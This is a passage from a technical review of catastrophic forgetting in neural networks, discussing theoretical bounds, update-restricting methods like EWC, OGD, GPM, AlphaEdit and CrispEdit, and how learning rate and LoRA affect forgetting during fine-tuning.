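ρ cannot exceed 1, because the output at Θ* is at least 1 in size and G must be at least as large as the output's slope in the direction of Θ*. In the best case, where ρ is 1, the bound for ten tasks falls to 1% of its initial value after about 184 random rounds. If ρ is 0.1, this takes about 18,400 rounds. Schliserman and colleagues expect ρ to fall with depth, because G typically grows exponentially with the number of layers while r grows only linearly.

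The "close enough" condition is also strict. For ten tasks, the starting weights must lie within 0.6%/(r − 1) of the length of Θ* even in the best case, which is 0.6% for r = 2 and 0.07% for r = 10. Schliserman and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may start near a joint solution because their loss on new tasks is often small, but a small loss doesn't imply that the weights are this close.

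The smoothness assumption excludes ordinary ReLU networks, which have kinks, but allows squared ReLU. As written, the bounds G and β must hold for all possible weights. No network with several trained layers can satisfy this, because its slope grows without limit as the weights grow. Bounds that hold near Θ* should be enough for a local result.

Like the rates for linear models, this guarantee requires the tasks to recur. For a single round of fine-tuning, treating fine-tuning as a projection gives a simpler bound that also holds for curved solution sets. Let D be the distance from the old weights to the nearest joint solution. That solution also solves the new task, so the projection moves the weights by at most D. If the old task had zero hinge loss before fine-tuning, its loss afterwards is at most GD. As in the linear case, finding D generally requires the old data.

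### A bound based on algorithmic stability

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, derive a bound that doesn't depend on the architecture. It applies to SGD with one random example per step. L is the largest slope of the loss on any example, and β limits how fast that slope can change. For one old and one new task, each with n examples and N steps at a constant learning rate c, the bound for convex losses is

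expected forgetting ≤ −A + ½βc²L²N + 4cL²N/n.

A, the cumulative gradient alignment, is the expected sum, over all steps on the new task, of the learning rate times the inner product of the old-task and new-task gradients. Each term in the sum is the interference term from the expansion of a single step. If the gradients mostly agree, A is positive and the bound falls.

The second term accounts for curvature. It is proportional to the number of steps N and the square of the learning rate c, so halving c and doubling N halves it.

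The last term covers the difference between training and test loss on the old task, before and after the new training. To derive it, Zheng and colleagues compare two training runs that differ in one old example. SGD draws that example with probability 1/n at each step, and each draw increases the distance between the two runs' weights by at most 2cL. If the loss is convex and c is at most 2/β, steps on the other examples never increase this distance. After N steps on the old task, the expected distance is therefore at most 2cLN/n, which changes the expected loss by at most 2cL²N/n. The bound counts this change twice, once before and once after the new training, which gives the factor of 4.

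Zheng and colleagues give no values of L or β for large models, so any calculation for one is only an illustration. Take c = 0.00001, L = 10, β = 1,000, N = 1,000 and n = 10,000:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Gradient alignment, −A | between −1 and 1 |
| Curvature, ½βc²L²N | 0.005 |
| Training–test gaps, 4cL²N/n | 0.0004 |

The bound depends almost entirely on A. Computing A requires old data and the whole path of the weights, so we can't compute it before training. Without it, we have to assume the worst value, −1, which gives a bound of about 1 nat. That is no better than multiplying the largest slope by the greatest distance the weights could travel.

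A language model's loss is not convex in its weights, so the two imaginary runs can drift further apart at every step. The non-convex theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1, which excludes the usual −log p, and a learning rate that decays as c/(t + 1), where t counts the steps from 0. With c increased to 0.0013, so that the learning rates still add up to 0.01, the curvature term is about 0.18 and the two gaps together are about 0.1. The bound is then 0.28 − A on a scale that ends at 1. It can therefore explain a run afterwards, but it gives little information about a large model in advance.

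Zheng and colleagues tested the trends on an image classifier that learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 ten at a time. With a constant learning rate, the measured alignment was large and positive, yet these runs generally forgot more than those with decaying rates, so curvature and noise must have outweighed the alignment. A learning rate that kept decaying across all ten tasks held forgetting close to zero but gave the lowest average accuracy, since the network learned less of each new task.

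In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) derive bounds that have no alignment term and apply to a single pass through each task's data. These bounds also require convex losses, and they measure forgetting by the distance between the weights and each old task's optimum. That distance can be large even when the loss has barely changed.

### Limits on memory

Some limits apply to every learning method. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, consider a learner that goes through a sequence of tasks once, where one function in a known class solves them all. The learner may draw as many examples from each task as it likes but can carry only a limited number of bits forward. At the end it must, with 99% probability, have an error rate of at most ε on every task.

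They prove that some classes of functions require memory of order

kdb/ε bits

for k + 1 tasks. Here b is the number of bits needed to describe one input, and d is proportional to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how complex the class is. The theorem requires ε to be at most 0.01 and b to be at least a constant times log(kd/ε). This is roughly the memory needed to store enough examples to relearn every task, so no method can do much better than keeping the data.

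The joint solution can be far smaller. Ignoring constants, with k = 100, d = 1,000, b = 100 and ε = 0.01, the learner needs about a billion bits to find a function that takes about 100,000 bits to write down.

In a simplified version of the proof, each of the first k tasks contains d marked points from its own block of inputs, all labelled 1. A learner that always answers 1 makes no errors on these tasks. In the last task, many of the other points in one block are labelled 0, so the learner must distinguish them from that block's marked points. This could be any of the k blocks, so the learner must either have stored the marked points in all of them or memorise the last task's long list of zeros, which takes just as much memory.

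This bound is a worst case, for a class that Chen and colleagues built to prove it. Real tasks may share structure that saves memory. The weights also count as memory in the bound, and a model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that such a model must forget when we fine-tune it once.

Revisiting the tasks greatly reduces the memory needed. A learner that makes c passes over the tasks (c is not a learning rate here) needs about (k/ε)^(2/c) × db bits, ignoring logarithmic factors and powers of c. In the example above, the multiplier on db falls from 10,000 for a single pass to 100 for four passes and 10 for eight. The method gives more weight to examples that earlier predictors got wrong, then combines the predictors by a vote, so the result may lie outside the original class. Learners that must choose a function from that class save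 far less memory by revisiting tasks.

### The hardness of never forgetting

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, study what a learner needs in order to never forget, whatever tasks come next. They call a learner optimal if, after each task, its weights meet a chosen standard on every task so far. The weights that meet the standard on a task form that task's solution set, so after each task an optimal learner must find a point in the intersection of the solution sets of all tasks so far.

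Their first theorem states that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the possible solution sets include all polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. No known algorithm solves every NP-hard problem in reasonable time. The argument is that finding a point in the intersection of solution sets is at least as hard as deciding whether that intersection is empty.

Two polytopes may not overlap, and then no learner can be optimal under the definition as stated. The theorem makes more sense if the learner must find a joint solution whenever one exists. The hardness also depends on how the learner stores the sets. Knoblauch and colleagues illustrate the theorem with linear models whose errors must stay below a limit, so a list of linear inequalities describes each solution set. Linear programming can find a common point of such sets in polynomial time, which means the hardness does not seem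 to apply to their own example.

The second theorem is about memory. Under some regularity conditions, an optimal learner must be able to reconstruct at least one representative of every group of equivalent solutions that is still acceptable. Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory. Suppose, for example, that the old tasks leave a line of acceptable weights, and that a future task might accept only one point, which could be anywhere on that line. A learner that has lost track of part of the line may then miss the only weights that work for all the tasks.

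Perfect memory does not always require storing all the data. Two numbers describe a line in the plane, and one d × d matrix and a minimum are enough for linear regression with d weights. We know of no comparably short description of the solution sets of neural networks. Knoblauch and colleagues think this is why replay has generally worked better than penalties on weight changes, since stored examples are an approximate record of which weights remain acceptable.

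## Experiments with methods that restrict the update

Several training methods store a compressed record of an old skill instead of its data, and use the record to restrict later updates. Each method relies on an assumption from the theorems, such as that the loss on the old skill is nearly quadratic or that the sensitive subspace stays fixed, so experiments with these methods also test the theory.

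### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After training on task A, EWC stores the weights θ_A and an importance F_i for each weight. It then trains on task B with the loss

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)².

The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts.

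The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If the two datasets are independent given the weights, then

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant.

The first term on the right is the negative of the new loss. The second contains all the information about the weights from the old data. EWC approximates this second term with the logarithm of a Gaussian centred on θ_A, which is quadratic, and takes its curvature from the Fisher matrix. The penalty is therefore a quadratic approximation of the old loss.

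EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. This discards no information in the toy model with old loss a² and new loss (a + b − 3)², because the old loss depends only on a. The penalty therefore equals the old loss, and training reaches the joint solution. An equal penalty on both weights, a² + b², leads to a = b = 1, with a loss of 1 on each task.

A diagonal penalty can fail when the old skill depends on a combination of weights. If the old loss is (a + b)² and the new one is (a − 1)², the weights (1, −1) bring both to zero. But the diagonal penalty with λ = 1 is a² + b², so training ends at (0.5, 0), with a loss of 0.25 on each task. A penalty using the full matrix would have led to (1, −1).

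Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted MNIST, where each task shuffles the pixels of handwritten digits in its own fixed way. With plain SGD, a network that learned three such tasks quickly forgot the earlier ones. An equal penalty on every weight reduced the forgetting but prevented the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned all three tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. Its error rate grew only modestly on longer sequences.

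They then trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. An agent could earn up to 1 point per game, for playing at human level or better. Without EWC, an agent's total score across the ten games stayed below 1. With EWC, agents learned several games, but scored less than ten separately trained networks would have. These agents also had a few weights reserved for each game and a short-term replay memory, so the penalty was not their only protection against forgetting.

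To find out why EWC fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise that was smaller on important weights did less harm than equal noise on all weights, so the diagonal of the Fisher matrix carries some information about importance. But noise confined to directions with no estimated importance did as much damage as the noise that was smaller on important weights, when it should have done none. They concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights are unimportant, which means that a low Fisher value doesn't guarantee that changing a weight is safe.

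Wiest (2026) identifies one possible reason in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*. EWC usually uses the empirical Fisher matrix, in which examples that the model already fits well hardly count, although later training can still make the model forget them. This flaw may matter little in practice once λ is tuned, since van de Ven's image classifiers did almost as well with the empirical version as with the exact one.

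### Huszár's objection

With more than two tasks, EWC can use a separate penalty for each earlier task, which pulls the weights toward their values at the end of training on that task. Huszár (2017) showed in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* that this counts the earlier tasks more than once. The weights after task B already reflect the penalty for task A, so a penalty for moving away from them protects A as well as B.

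Suppose a model has one weight, and three tasks have losses ½θ², ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 2)². Training on all three together gives θ = 1. Training in sequence with λ = 1 gives 0 after the first task and 0.5 after the second. Separate penalties around 0 and 0.5 then give 0.83 after the third, which is too close to the first task's optimum. Huszár's version uses a single penalty around the latest weights and adds together the importances of all earlier tasks. In this example, the penalty has strength 2 around 0.5 and gives θ = 1, the same as joint training. Its memory use also doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

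The EWC team replied in 2018 that its penalty was empirically valid. Both sides can be right, because Huszár notes that a larger λ for later tasks can offset the bias, and an automatic search for λ may hide it completely. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) describes later work that used both forms of the penalty. However, only the single penalty approximates the total loss on old tasks, which is the quantity to be bounded.

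### Orthogonal gradient descent

A penalty makes some changes expensive, whereas a projection forbids them. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, proposed the following procedure, known as OGD:

1. After training on a task, take a sample of its examples. For each, compute the gradient of the network's score for the correct class.
2. Subtract the components of this gradient that lie along directions already in storage, and store the rest as a new direction v.
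3. On the next task, compute the gradient g of the new loss and remove its component along every stored direction: g̃ = g − Σ (g·v / v·v) v.
4. Move the weights by −ηg̃.

Suppose a model has two weights, with stored direction v = (0.8, 0.6) and new gradient g = (1, 2). Then g·v = 2 and v·v = 1, so the component to remove is (1.6, 1.2), which leaves g̃ = (−0.6, 0.8). With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step would change the old score by −0.2, while the projected step leaves it unchanged to first order. The new loss still falls, but only a fifth as fast, because g·g̃ is 1 and g·g is 5.

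The procedure uses gradients of scores because the gradient of the loss is close to zero on examples that the network fits well. This avoids the flaw that Wiest found in EWC.

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) is robust to forgetting in the kernel regime, where the gradients it stores from earlier tasks stay constant. In an ordinary network, those gradients change as the weights change, and OGD cannot recompute them without the old data. Farajtabar and colleagues found that OGD performed worse with large learning rates, as we would expect if the stored gradients go out of date.

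They tested it on five permuted-MNIST tasks, with these accuracies after the last one:

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 60.6% | 77.6% | 79.9% | 87.7% | 92.4% |
| EWC | 64.5% | 77.1% | 80.4% | 87.9% | 93.0% |
| OGD | 79.5% | 88.9% | 89.6% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| A-GEM | 85.5% | 87.0% | 89.6% | 91.2% | 93.9% |
| Training on all old data too | 93.2% | 91.5% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 88.4% |

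A-GEM stores old examples and corrects updates that would raise their average loss. It can compute that loss at the current weights, while OGD must rely on gradients it stored earlier. The two methods did about equally well on tasks 2 to 4, but A-GEM was six points better on task 1, whose stored gradients were the oldest. This result is consistent with the protected subspace drifting over time, although the methods also differ in other ways.

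OGD also needs far more memory. The network in these tests had about 90,000 weights, so one stored gradient took over a hundred times the space of one 784-pixel image. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) points out that both the memory and the work per step grow with the number of stored gradients times the number of weights. For a language model, storing 200 gradients would take 200 times the memory of the model itself.

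### Gradient projection memory

Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, reduced this overhead by protecting the directions of each layer's inputs instead of gradient directions. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the gradient for W on one example is δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal at the layer's output, so every row of the gradient is a multiple of x. If the directions of old inputs are removed from each row of a new gradient, the update doesn't change the layer's output for those inputs.

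The method, GPM, works as follows:

1. After the first task, run a sample of its examples through the network and collect the inputs to each layer in a matrix R.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the main directions of R. Store as many as it takes to capture a chosen share of its squared length, typically 95% to 99%, as the columns of a matrix M.
3. On the next task, replace each layer's gradient G with G − GMMᵀ before the update.
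4. After that task, collect its layer inputs, remove the parts that M already covers, and add main directions of the remainder until M captures the chosen share again.

If the old input to a layer is (0.8, 0.6) and one row of the new gradient is (1, 2), step 3 again gives (−0.6, 0.8). But now the layer's output on the old input stays exactly the same, not just the same to first order, however far the weights move in the permitted directions.

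This also keeps the protected subspace in place. The first layer's inputs are the data, which never change. If that layer responds to old data as before, the second layer's inputs stay the same, and so on through the network. Complete protection of every layer's inputs would therefore remove the need to keep updating the protected subspace, which Springer and colleagues argue projection methods must do. In practice, GPM leaves the last 1% to 5% of the squared length unprotected, so small errors can pass from layer to layer.

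Saha and colleagues compared GPM with EWC and with replay. The store of old examples for replay was about as large as GPM's memory could become. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training, and the share of its maximum memory that GPM had used:

| Tasks | EWC | Replay | GPM | Joint training | GPM memory used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 permuted-MNIST tasks | 90.0% | 87.2% | 93.9% | 96.7% | 69% |
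| CIFAR-100 in 10 parts | 68.8% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 79.6% | about 55% |
| miniImageNet in 20 parts | 52.0% | 58.9% | 60.4% | 69.5% | 76% |
| 5 different image datasets | 88.6% | 88.3% | 91.2% | 91.5% | 78% |

On CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, GPM's average forgetting rounded to zero at two decimal places, but its final accuracy was seven to nine points below that of joint training. Most of that gap must come from learning each task less well in the first place. The restriction on updates may be responsible, but joint training also has the advantage of learning from all the data at once.

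The last column shows how quickly tasks use up the directions available for new learning. Five unrelated datasets used 78% of them, a larger share than 20 related tasks used. A layer with 100 inputs has only 100 input directions, and once GPM stores one, it blocks updates along that direction for every unit in the layer. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that once the memory is full, the network can learn nothing new. Storing fewer directions postpones this but allows more forgetting.

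The rankings in these early benchmarks deserve little weight. In Farajtabar and colleagues' table, OGD averages 88.4% and EWC 80.6%. In Saha and colleagues' test on ten permuted tasks, with hidden layers of the same size, OGD reached 82.6% and EWC 90.0%. The number of tasks differed, but differences in how each team tuned its baselines probably explain much of the reversal.

### Null-space editing of language models

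In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used a similar projection to edit individual facts in language models. They treated certain weight matrices as a memory, in which an input vector (the key) represents something like "the capital of France" and the output (the value) represents the answer. An edit must change such a matrix, W, so that new keys produce new values. AlphaEdit also requires the change to preserve the outputs for a matrix K₀ of keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. The changes that meet this requirement form the null space of K₀.

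The keys far outnumber their dimensions, so an exact null space would probably leave no room for the update. Fang and colleagues therefore treat every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as free for the update. The proof that old knowledge stays intact holds exactly only when those eigenvalues are zero, and only for the keys in the sample.

They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and compared AlphaEdit with MEMIT, which penalises changes to the outputs for K₀ instead of forbidding them. The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false replacements. "Edits" is the share of edits after which the model prefers the new answer to the old one, and "neighbours" measures how well related facts that should not change survive:

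| Model | Edits, MEMIT | Edits, AlphaEdit | Neighbours, unedited | Neighbours, MEMIT | Neighbours, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 65.7% | 98.9% | 89.5% | 51.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J-6B | 98.6% | 99.8% | 83.1% | 63.6% | 75.5% |
| GPT2-XL | 94.7% | 99.5% | 78.5% | 60.5% | 66.4% |

The projection outperformed the penalty in every comparison, but LLaMA3 still lost over 20 points on neighbouring facts, the ones most similar to those edited. The guarantee for sampled keys therefore did not extend to these facts. Fang and colleagues found no loss on six general language tests, even after 3,000 edits.

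Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 edits, though the edited models often wrote incoherent text. When they continued to 5,000 edits, all four models they tested ranked the new answer above the old one only 48% to 49% of the time. A model that had lost both answers would score about 50%, so the edits had effectively vanished. By 10,000 edits, LLaMA3-8B's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1.

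Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up, but they did not measure this. GPT-J's edit score rose from 48% at 5,000 edits to 98% at 10,000, and it is hard to see how later edits could restore thousands of earlier ones. They leave open whether this recovery is an artefact of the evaluation. The decline on general tests is therefore better evidence of a limit than the low edit score at 5,000 edits.

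How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the architecture. In Qwen2.5-3B, 99.8% of the edits worked, but in Gemma-2-2B only 45% did. Gemma rescales the edited layer's output before passing it on, which breaks AlphaEdit's assumption that the edit adds linearly to the network's internal state.

### Low-curvature projection

*CrispEdit* relaxes the restriction by protecting the model's predictions instead of each layer's outputs. Any weight update that preserves a layer's outputs also preserves the predictions, but many changes to those outputs don't affect the predictions. The paper proves that, for a single layer, the update directions AlphaEdit permits are a subset of those with zero Gauss–Newton curvature.

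The method estimates the curvature from reference text, using K-FAC's two small matrices per layer. It then fine-tunes on the new facts. At each step, it rotates the gradient into the eigenbasis of those matrices, sets the high-curvature components to zero, and rotates the result back.

CrispEdit limits a Bregman divergence, which is the rise in loss minus the part estimated from its slope with respect to the outputs, so it doesn't need to assume that the model starts at an optimum. With the usual softmax and cross-entropy loss, this divergence equals KL(before‖after) on the reference text. The constraint therefore limits how much the predictions change, but the loss can still rise because the divergence leaves out the slope's contribution. The constraint also relies on the quadratic approximation, so it gives no guarantee for large updates.

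In a small test, *CrispEdit* fine-tuned a digit classifier on pictures of clothing. Projection based on the Hessian gave the best balance between old and new accuracy, with Gauss–Newton and K-FAC close behind. Projection based on layer inputs did worse. The method recalculated the protected subspace whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%, so the test doesn't show that a fixed subspace would have been enough. Su and Zhang found that the sensitivities of individual facts can change substantially within one short fine-tuning run.

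The main experiment taught LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct 3,000 facts from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. LLaMA wrote free-form answers, which a second language model judged. The edit success column gives results for questions in a question-and-answer format, and the other columns give scores for general knowledge, instruction-following and school mathematics.

| Method | Edit success | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K | Time |
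|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 69.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 5 min |
| Fine-tuning one chosen layer | 69.5% | 69.5 | 70.1 | 75.5 | 22 min |
| Projection on layer inputs (Adam-NSCL) | 16.6% | 69.2 | 29.6 | 39.5 | 29 min |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 52.7 | 47.7 | 45.5 | 7 h 19 min |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 69.5 | 67.9 | 76.0 | 4 min |

Ordinary fine-tuning left the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, intact, but performance on mathematics and instruction-following collapsed, so MMLU alone would not have shown the damage. After 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, the MMLU score fell by 17 points, although Fang and colleagues had reported no loss on their own tests after the same number of edits.

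AlphaEdit had a higher success rate than CrispEdit in two other comparisons. On CounterFact questions without the question-and-answer format, AlphaEdit succeeded on 50.5% and CrispEdit on 38.4%. On WikiBigEdit, another set of facts, AlphaEdit succeeded on 73.9% and CrispEdit on 28.4%. But AlphaEdit's scores on the general tests again fell by a large amount, and CrispEdit's did not.

CrispEdit trained only one weight matrix in each of five layers, so these results don't test constrained fine-tuning of a whole language model. They suggest that large models have considerable room for new facts, since the method still worked well with 10,000 edits. It also preserved general abilities when it protected directions that held only half of the estimated curvature. Evidently, the updates caused little forgetting through the many directions with small eigenvalues, although together these could have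 caused a lot.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

A plain penalty on distance did worse than EWC in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' test. This agrees with Taheri and colleagues' theorem that, in their setting, such a penalty is no better than a lower learning rate. But Kirkpatrick and colleagues show only one curve for the plain penalty, on three digit-classification tasks. In the language-model comparison, the simplest restriction, fine-tuning one chosen layer, did surprisingly well. It preserved the general scores about as well as CrispEdit, and the model learned 69.5% of the facts. Its performance dropped significantly at 10,000 facts, presumably because a single layer had too little capacity.

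Replay performs more competitively against these methods. A-GEM roughly matched OGD with a fraction of the memory, and small replay stores came within two points of GPM on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet. Saha and colleagues also found that a replay method beat GPM when the network had to distinguish classes from different tasks without being told which task each image came from. They consider some replay inevitable in that setting. The network must learn to compare old classes with new ones there, so protecting its old responses isn't enough.

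Neither Fang and colleagues nor *CrispEdit* compared their language-model results with replay. *CrispEdit* argues that training on the reference data would take a lot of compute because the reference samples usually far outnumber the edits. Yet its tests show that 100 reference samples are enough to estimate the curvature, and mixing 100 samples into training on 3,000 facts would add very little compute. The model might overfit such a small sample, but without a comparison with replay, we can't tell how much of CrispEdit's success comes from the projection and how much any use of old text would have achieved.

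## Experiments on learning rate, LoRA and length of pretraining

Many developers fine-tune without any special protection for old skills, but how much the model forgets still depends on the learning rate, whether they train all the weights or use LoRA, which pretrained model they start from, and the order in which they train on several datasets. Experiments on these choices are easy to misread because a model that learns less of the new task usually forgets less too. The fairest experiments compare methods at equal performance on the new task, or plot performance on old tasks against performance on the new one for many runs and compare the curves.

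### Learning rate

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with an assistant. At any given loss on the fine-tuning data, the models trained with higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability. Because they matched the runs on training loss, the models may not have been equally good at new conversations.

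Their explanation is that large steps cause more drift in the model's internal representations for the same reduction in loss. Within a single step, the drift grew roughly in proportion to the step's length, while each further increase in length lowered the loss by less. For example, if the loss has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 1, a step of length 0.1 lowers it by 0.095 and a step of length 1 lowers it by 0.5, so the small step achieves almost twice as much per unit of distance. The explanation holds provided that the drift from successive steps adds up and doesn't cancel.

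Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, derive a bound on the forgetting from one step. If the inputs and weights stay bounded and the activation functions are smooth, an SGD step with learning rate η on a batch with loss L raises the old loss by at most

C₁ η√L + C₂ η²L.

The proof limits the length of the step and then its effect:

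1. The gradient of the new loss with respect to the network's final scores is p − q, where p holds the predicted probabilities and q the target ones. By Pinsker's inequality, the length of p − q is at most √(2 KL(q‖p)), and this divergence is at most L.
2. If a weight change of length 1 changes the scores by at most M, the gradient with respect to the weights is at most M√(2L) long. Averaging over tokens and examples preserves this limit because the square root is concave.
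3. The step is therefore at most ηM√(2L) long. By Taylor's theorem, it changes the log-probability of any old answer by at most G times this length plus H/2 times its square, where G and H are the largest slope and curvature of any log-probability. This gives C₁ = √2 GM and C₂ = HM².

The bound is loose. If a training token has one correct answer with probability p, the length of p − q is at most √2(1 − p). This limit is 0.014 when p is 0.99 and 1.4 when p is 0.01, while step 1 gives limits of 0.14 and 3.0. The bound also assumes that every training step points in the most harmful direction, and its constants are unknown for real models. Prashant and colleagues use it only to motivate a schedule.

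The schedule, called FINCH, sets the learning rate to a constant divided by √L, where L is the loss averaged over recent batches, and caps the rate at 0.00005. Below the cap, quadrupling the loss halves the rate. This scaling keeps the first term of the bound the same at every step, so the bound on total forgetting grows in proportion to the number of steps.

The theorem covers SGD, but the experiments used AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the size of that weight's recent gradients. A high loss therefore no longer leads to a proportionally longer step, so the evidence for FINCH comes mainly from its experimental results.

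Prashant and colleagues tested it on chemistry questions, instructions in Galician, and facts about 200 fictional authors. The table shows accuracy on the author facts and the average change, in percentage points, on four tests of general ability. The STM method ignores tokens the model predicts poorly.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, old tests | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, old tests |
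|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| SFT, low learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| STM | 53.8% | +0.6 | 50.8% | −3.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

With STM, Qwen kept its old skills but learned almost nothing new. FINCH matched ordinary SFT on the new facts, so its advantage doesn't come from learning less. It reduced forgetting by 93% across all three tasks and both models, though gains on some tests can offset losses on others in this figure. On Qwen, the error in the model's stated confidence still rose by 9.1 points with FINCH, compared with 14.7 with ordinary SFT.

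The comparison with a lower learning rate is less complete. The table includes the ordinary SFT run that did best on the new task and a run at the highest rate that kept forgetting below two points, but nothing in between. Ordinary SFT at an intermediate rate might have reached, say, 82% with much less forgetting than 9.6 points. Clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, was no substitute for FINCH. With a limit of 0.01 instead of 1, Qwen reached 81.8% but still lost 8.3 points. This is unsurprising because AdamW largely cancels any constant rescaling of the gradients.

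Developers often choose a learning rate by the new-task score alone. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) recommends testing old skills as well, and finds that a few tests are enough. In Qwen2.5-7B, most old skills rose and fell together across training settings. When the model was fine-tuned on a science task, three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and safety, led to the same choice of checkpoint as the full set. The same three tests also worked for two other tasks.

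### LoRA against full fine-tuning

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or smaller sets of questions and answers. In the table, "new skill" is the best score on programming or school mathematics at any point in training. "Old skills" is the average score on three tests of common sense and science, mostly measured late in training. The LoRA scores are for rank 256, except the old-skills score after training on code questions, which is for rank 64.

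| Training data | New skill, full | New skill, LoRA | Old skills, full | Old skills, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Code, questions | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics, questions | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

Their plots of old against new skills allow a fairer comparison. On code questions, rank-256 LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. On mathematics questions, full fine-tuning forgot slightly less when both methods had learned the same amount. The title is therefore right about typical runs, but LoRA did not always offer a better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

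Biderman and colleagues had tuned the learning rate for each method to learn the new task as well as possible. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* reproduced their result this way, then added runs at other learning rates and checkpoints from the middle of training. With these included, every LoRA checkpoint in GPT-2-small had a full fine-tuning checkpoint that learned at least as much and forgot less, for mathematics, instructions and code. Full fine-tuning also did better in Llama-2-7B, but the paper tested that model only on mathematics, where full fine-tuning already had the advantage in 2024. The result also depends on fine-tuning with the same optimizer as in pretraining. For the same amount of learning, models pretrained with AdamW forgot more when fine-tuned with Muon, a newer optimizer, and models pretrained with Muon forgot more when fine-tuned with AdamW.

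### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning also change the weight matrices in different ways. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of terms σuvᵀ, each of which turns input along a direction v into output along a direction u with strength σ. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA often adds strong terms whose u does not closely match any u in the original matrix. They call these terms intruder dimensions and found almost none after full fine-tuning. An intruder can still be a mixture of old directions, since an equal mixture of 4,096 of them has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

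Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruders cause forgetting by weakening the strongest one in each matrix after training. In Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics questions, reducing it to 30% of its strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders contribute to forgetting and aren't essential to the new skill. But they can't be the main cause of forgetting in general, because full fine-tuning produces almost none and still caused more forgetting than LoRA in the paper's single-task comparisons, including some with equal accuracy on the new task.

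The ranking reversed when a small language model, RoBERTa, learned six tasks in sequence. LoRA lost earlier skills faster than full fine-tuning, although both had learned the first task equally well. Each task added its own intruder dimensions. A high learning rate could also make LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning on a single task.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate how strong an update must be to create an intruder. For a square matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, let

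φ(z) = the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²).

Adding a term of strength θ in a random direction creates a new largest singular value at the z above σ₁ where φ(z) = 1/θ. Since φ falls as z rises, the new value lies above a chosen point z₀ only if θ exceeds

θ̄ = 1/φ(z₀).

The formula for other matrices is similar. Dividing θ̄ by the largest singular value of a layer's LoRA update gives the factor by which one could scale the update before an intruder appears.

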